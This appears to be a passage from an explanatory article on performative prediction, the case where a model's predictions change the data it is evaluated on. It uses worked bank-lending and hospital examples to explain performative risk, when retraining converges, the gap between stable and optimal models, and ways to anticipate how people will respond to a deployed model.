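Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this situation by letting the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, such as the bank's cutoff or the weights in its score. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters θ. The model's expected loss on that distribution is its performative risk:

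PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) is drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, separate the two effects. If φ is the rule that was in use when the bank collected its data, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A held-out test measures only the first term. Suppose the loss is 1 for an approved applicant who defaults and 0 for everyone else. (A real bank would also count the good applicants it turned away.) The risk measured by the test is then 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The response adds 6 percentage points, so the performative risk is 8%.

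In the basic version of the map, a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what was deployed before it. Real applicants may take months to learn how a rule works, and later versions of the theory allow for these delays.

### Two explanations for the same records

Before releasing the classifier, the bank can't tell whether nobody will respond to it or 60 defaulters will raise their scores. Its past records are the same in both cases, but the default rate will be 5% in the first and 17.4% in the second.

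Records from an earlier lending rule may not show how predictions affect defaults. Suppose the bank already sets interest rates by predicted default risk. Higher rates may themselves cause defaults. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that if the old predictions were a fixed function of the inputs, their effect can't be identified from the records without further assumptions.

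A version of their linear example shows why. Let x measure an applicant's debts on a scale from 0 to 1. The old rule predicted a default risk of ŷ = 0.5x, and the records show an actual risk of 0.4x. Two explanations fit:

- Only debts matter, and the risk is 0.4x.
- Debts and predictions both matter, and the risk is 0.2x + 0.4ŷ.

Under the old rule, the second formula also gives 0.2x + 0.4 × 0.5x = 0.4x. If the bank now adopts a rule that predicts ŷ = x, the first explanation still gives an applicant with x = 0.5 a risk of 20%, but the second gives 30%. More records from the old rule wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the bank always gave people with equal debts the same prediction.

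### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

The 60 defaulters changed their inputs, but this did not affect who defaulted. In the interest rate example, the inputs stayed the same and the predictions affected who defaulted. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a bank might be able to handle the effect of interest rates by predicting the risk of default at a given rate. They consider changed inputs harder to deal with, because the changes break the correlations the model learned.

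A prediction can also cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts two hospital models. When one predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff arrange follow-up care that may prevent it, and a correct prediction then looks wrong. When the other predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. If they do, the patient dies, and the prediction looks right even if it was mistaken.

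Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning to hospital, and follow-up care halves that risk. Each predicted risk above 30% triggers a warning, and the hospital provides the care to those patients. The model correctly predicts 40% for all 100, so they all receive the care and only 20 return. The precision of the warnings falls from 40% to 20% because the care prevented half the returns. If the hospital now retrains the model on these patients, it will predict a 20% risk and the care will stop. Then 40 of the next 100 patients will return, and retraining on them will restart the warnings. The hospital could avoid this cycle by predicting the risk each patient would have without follow-up care, but that requires records of who received the care and data on comparable patients who didn't.

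### When retraining settles down

The hospital's model never settles because a small change in predicted risk, from just above 30% to just below it, causes a large change in outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of such responses with a number called sensitivity. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The right side contains the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a 0.1 change in one of the score's weights makes every applicant change an input by 0.02, then ε must be at least 0.2.

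In the idealised form of retraining, the bank uses a model, collects data from the resulting distribution, and replaces the model with the one that has the lowest expected loss on those data. The main result concerns this procedure and makes two assumptions about the loss:

- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ. As the parameters change, it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, so it has a single clear minimum. A large γ keeps the best parameters from moving far when the data change.
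- The loss is smooth with constant β. If a case or the parameters move by some distance, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times that distance. A small β means that changed data have little pull on the model.

Suppose two models are a distance of 1 apart. Their data are then at most ε apart, the slopes of the expected loss on those data differ by at most εβ, and the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ apart. If ε is less than γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and each retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point. Seven rounds remove at least 99% of the original distance to that point if the factor is 0.5, but it can take 44 rounds if the factor is 0.9.

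Retraining can still succeed when the condition fails, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues construct examples in which dropping any one assumption prevents convergence. In one, the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and the parameter jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters makes a convex loss strongly convex, so the result can cover regularised logistic regression. It doesn't cover neural networks in general, because their losses aren't convex in their weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later result that drops this requirement by measuring sensitivity in terms of predictions.

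Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on real credit records, using logistic regression. Their simulated applicants could change some inputs, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty that grew with the square of the change, and so moved the changeable inputs from x to x′ = x − εθ, where θ is the model's weights on those inputs and ε sets how strongly applicants respond. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was too large. This illustrates the theory but is weak evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers wrote the response into the simulation. To check the condition, a bank would have to know ε, which depends on how people will react.

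### A stable model and the best one

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Another model may still have a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can also represent loans. Let half the applicants have high debts (X = 1) and half low debts (X = −1). The model predicts a default risk of 0.5 + θX, and the prediction affects the interest rate, so the true risk is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.25θX. With squared error as the loss, three values of θ give these results:

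| Model | θ | Predicted risk, high debts | Actual risk, high debts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before predictions had any effect | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model's predictions match what happens after the bank uses them. The last model exaggerates the default risk of people with high debts by 10 percentage points, yet it has the smallest error. Its predictions push more of these people into default and help more people with low debts repay, which makes both groups easier to predict. It is best only by the chosen loss, and a borrower with high debts would be better off with either of the other models. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions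 influence the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

A bank can check that a model is stable by retraining it on current data, but this doesn't establish that the model is the best, because current data don't show how people would respond to other models. If people respond weakly, the difference between the stable and best models may not matter much. For a strongly convex loss, the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data move.

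### Outside changes at the same time

A bank's data also change for reasons unrelated to its model, such as a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of change:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is the part of the data at time t that doesn't respond to the model, and α_t is its share. Retraining now moves the model towards the current stable point whenever the sensitivity ε is less than γ/[(1 − α)β], where α is the smallest α_t over the period. If at least 40% of applicants never respond to the model, this limit is at least two-thirds higher than before. However, the stable point can move whenever P_t changes, so retraining may always be moving the model towards an out-of-date point.

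Lee and Zrnic simulated responses using credit data on 30,000 people. When the outside part changed at random every round, retraining did better if that part's share shrank quickly. When it stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share remained large.

This seems to conflict with a result in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. In the standard model of perfectly rational applicants, stable points can disappear as soon as some people don't respond. The results probably differ because rational applicants react abruptly to a cutoff, while Lee and Zrnic assume that the response changes gradually with the model.

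### Anticipating the response

Before fully releasing a classifier, a bank can sometimes estimate how the predictions will affect people's outcomes by comparing similar people who received different predictions in the past. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the bank must have recorded each prediction along with the inputs and the outcome. Without further assumptions, it can evaluate a new rule only if the old one sometimes gave the same kinds of people the predictions that the new rule would give them.

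In the debt example, the bank could have added random noise to its predictions, so that some applicants with x = 0.5 got a predicted risk of 25% and others 35%. If predictions affect defaults as in the second explanation, default rates in these groups would be 20% and 24%. The bank would need about 1,700 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also have to assign interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents.

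When predictions are classes, the bank can instead compare people just above and just below a cutoff, who are similar but received different predictions. This measures the effect only near the cutoff, unless the effects of inputs and predictions are additive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend such estimates for small, gradual updates. Their method also assumes that predictions don't change the inputs, so it wouldn't have revealed the 60 defaulters.

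To anticipate changes in the inputs, the bank can model applicants' incentives. In the usual model, called strategic classification, each applicant chooses the inputs that maximize their benefit minus the cost of changing them. If a loan is worth 50 to an applicant and each extra point on the score costs 1, everyone less than 50 points below the cutoff will raise their score, and nobody further below will. The bank could count these people in its old records and raise the cutoff by 50 points. But then some applicants who were already above the old cutoff and would have repaid would also have to pay to raise their scores.

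This approach requires knowing what people gain, how much money or effort each change takes and how well they understand the rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that the standard version assumes fully informed, rational people who all behave the same way. The rules that look best under these assumptions also place an especially heavy burden on the people they classify.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in Kenya that estimated how costly it was for people to change their behaviour. Researchers gave 1,557 people an app that imitated digital credit apps, which score applicants by how they use their phones. At the time, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. The app used similar data to decide on cash payments. In another version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and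 Knight (2018) report that modelling people's incentives to change their behaviour produces rules that remain stable even when people know them completely. Because the app paid out cash and not loans, the experiment tests changes in inputs but not in repayment.

The bank can also release the rule to a small group and observe the response directly. If it uses the rule for 100 applicants and they respond as in the first example, it will approve 46 and see 8 defaults. At the old rate of 5%, the chance of 8 or more defaults among 46 loans is about 2 in 1,000. This is a clear warning, but it comes only after borrowers have had time to default. The bank can count approvals immediately, but with so few applicants, 46 approvals instead of 40 could easily be chance.

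A limited release may also understate applicants' response, because people have less reason to learn about a rule that few lenders or branches use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about traffic predictions, which affect traffic more when millions of drivers follow them. The release must last long enough for applicants to learn the cutoff. Randomly choosing whole towns is probably better than randomly choosing individual applicants, because people in the same town share advice.

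Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that applies two slightly different models to two halves of the population at the same time and compares the models' losses. Since both halves face the same economy, a recession can't be mistaken for a response to one of the models. The comparison shows which model does better, and repeating it with other small changes can gradually improve the model. The method needs many releases when the model has many parameters, and each half must respond only to its own model.

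As with any stress test, the bank should set the limit beforehand. If it earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 1,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%. The 8 defaults among 46 loans are a rate of 17.4%, but the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the rule might still be profitable. If 300 applicants had responded in the same way, the margin would be about 6 points, and the bank could be fairly sure that the rule loses money.
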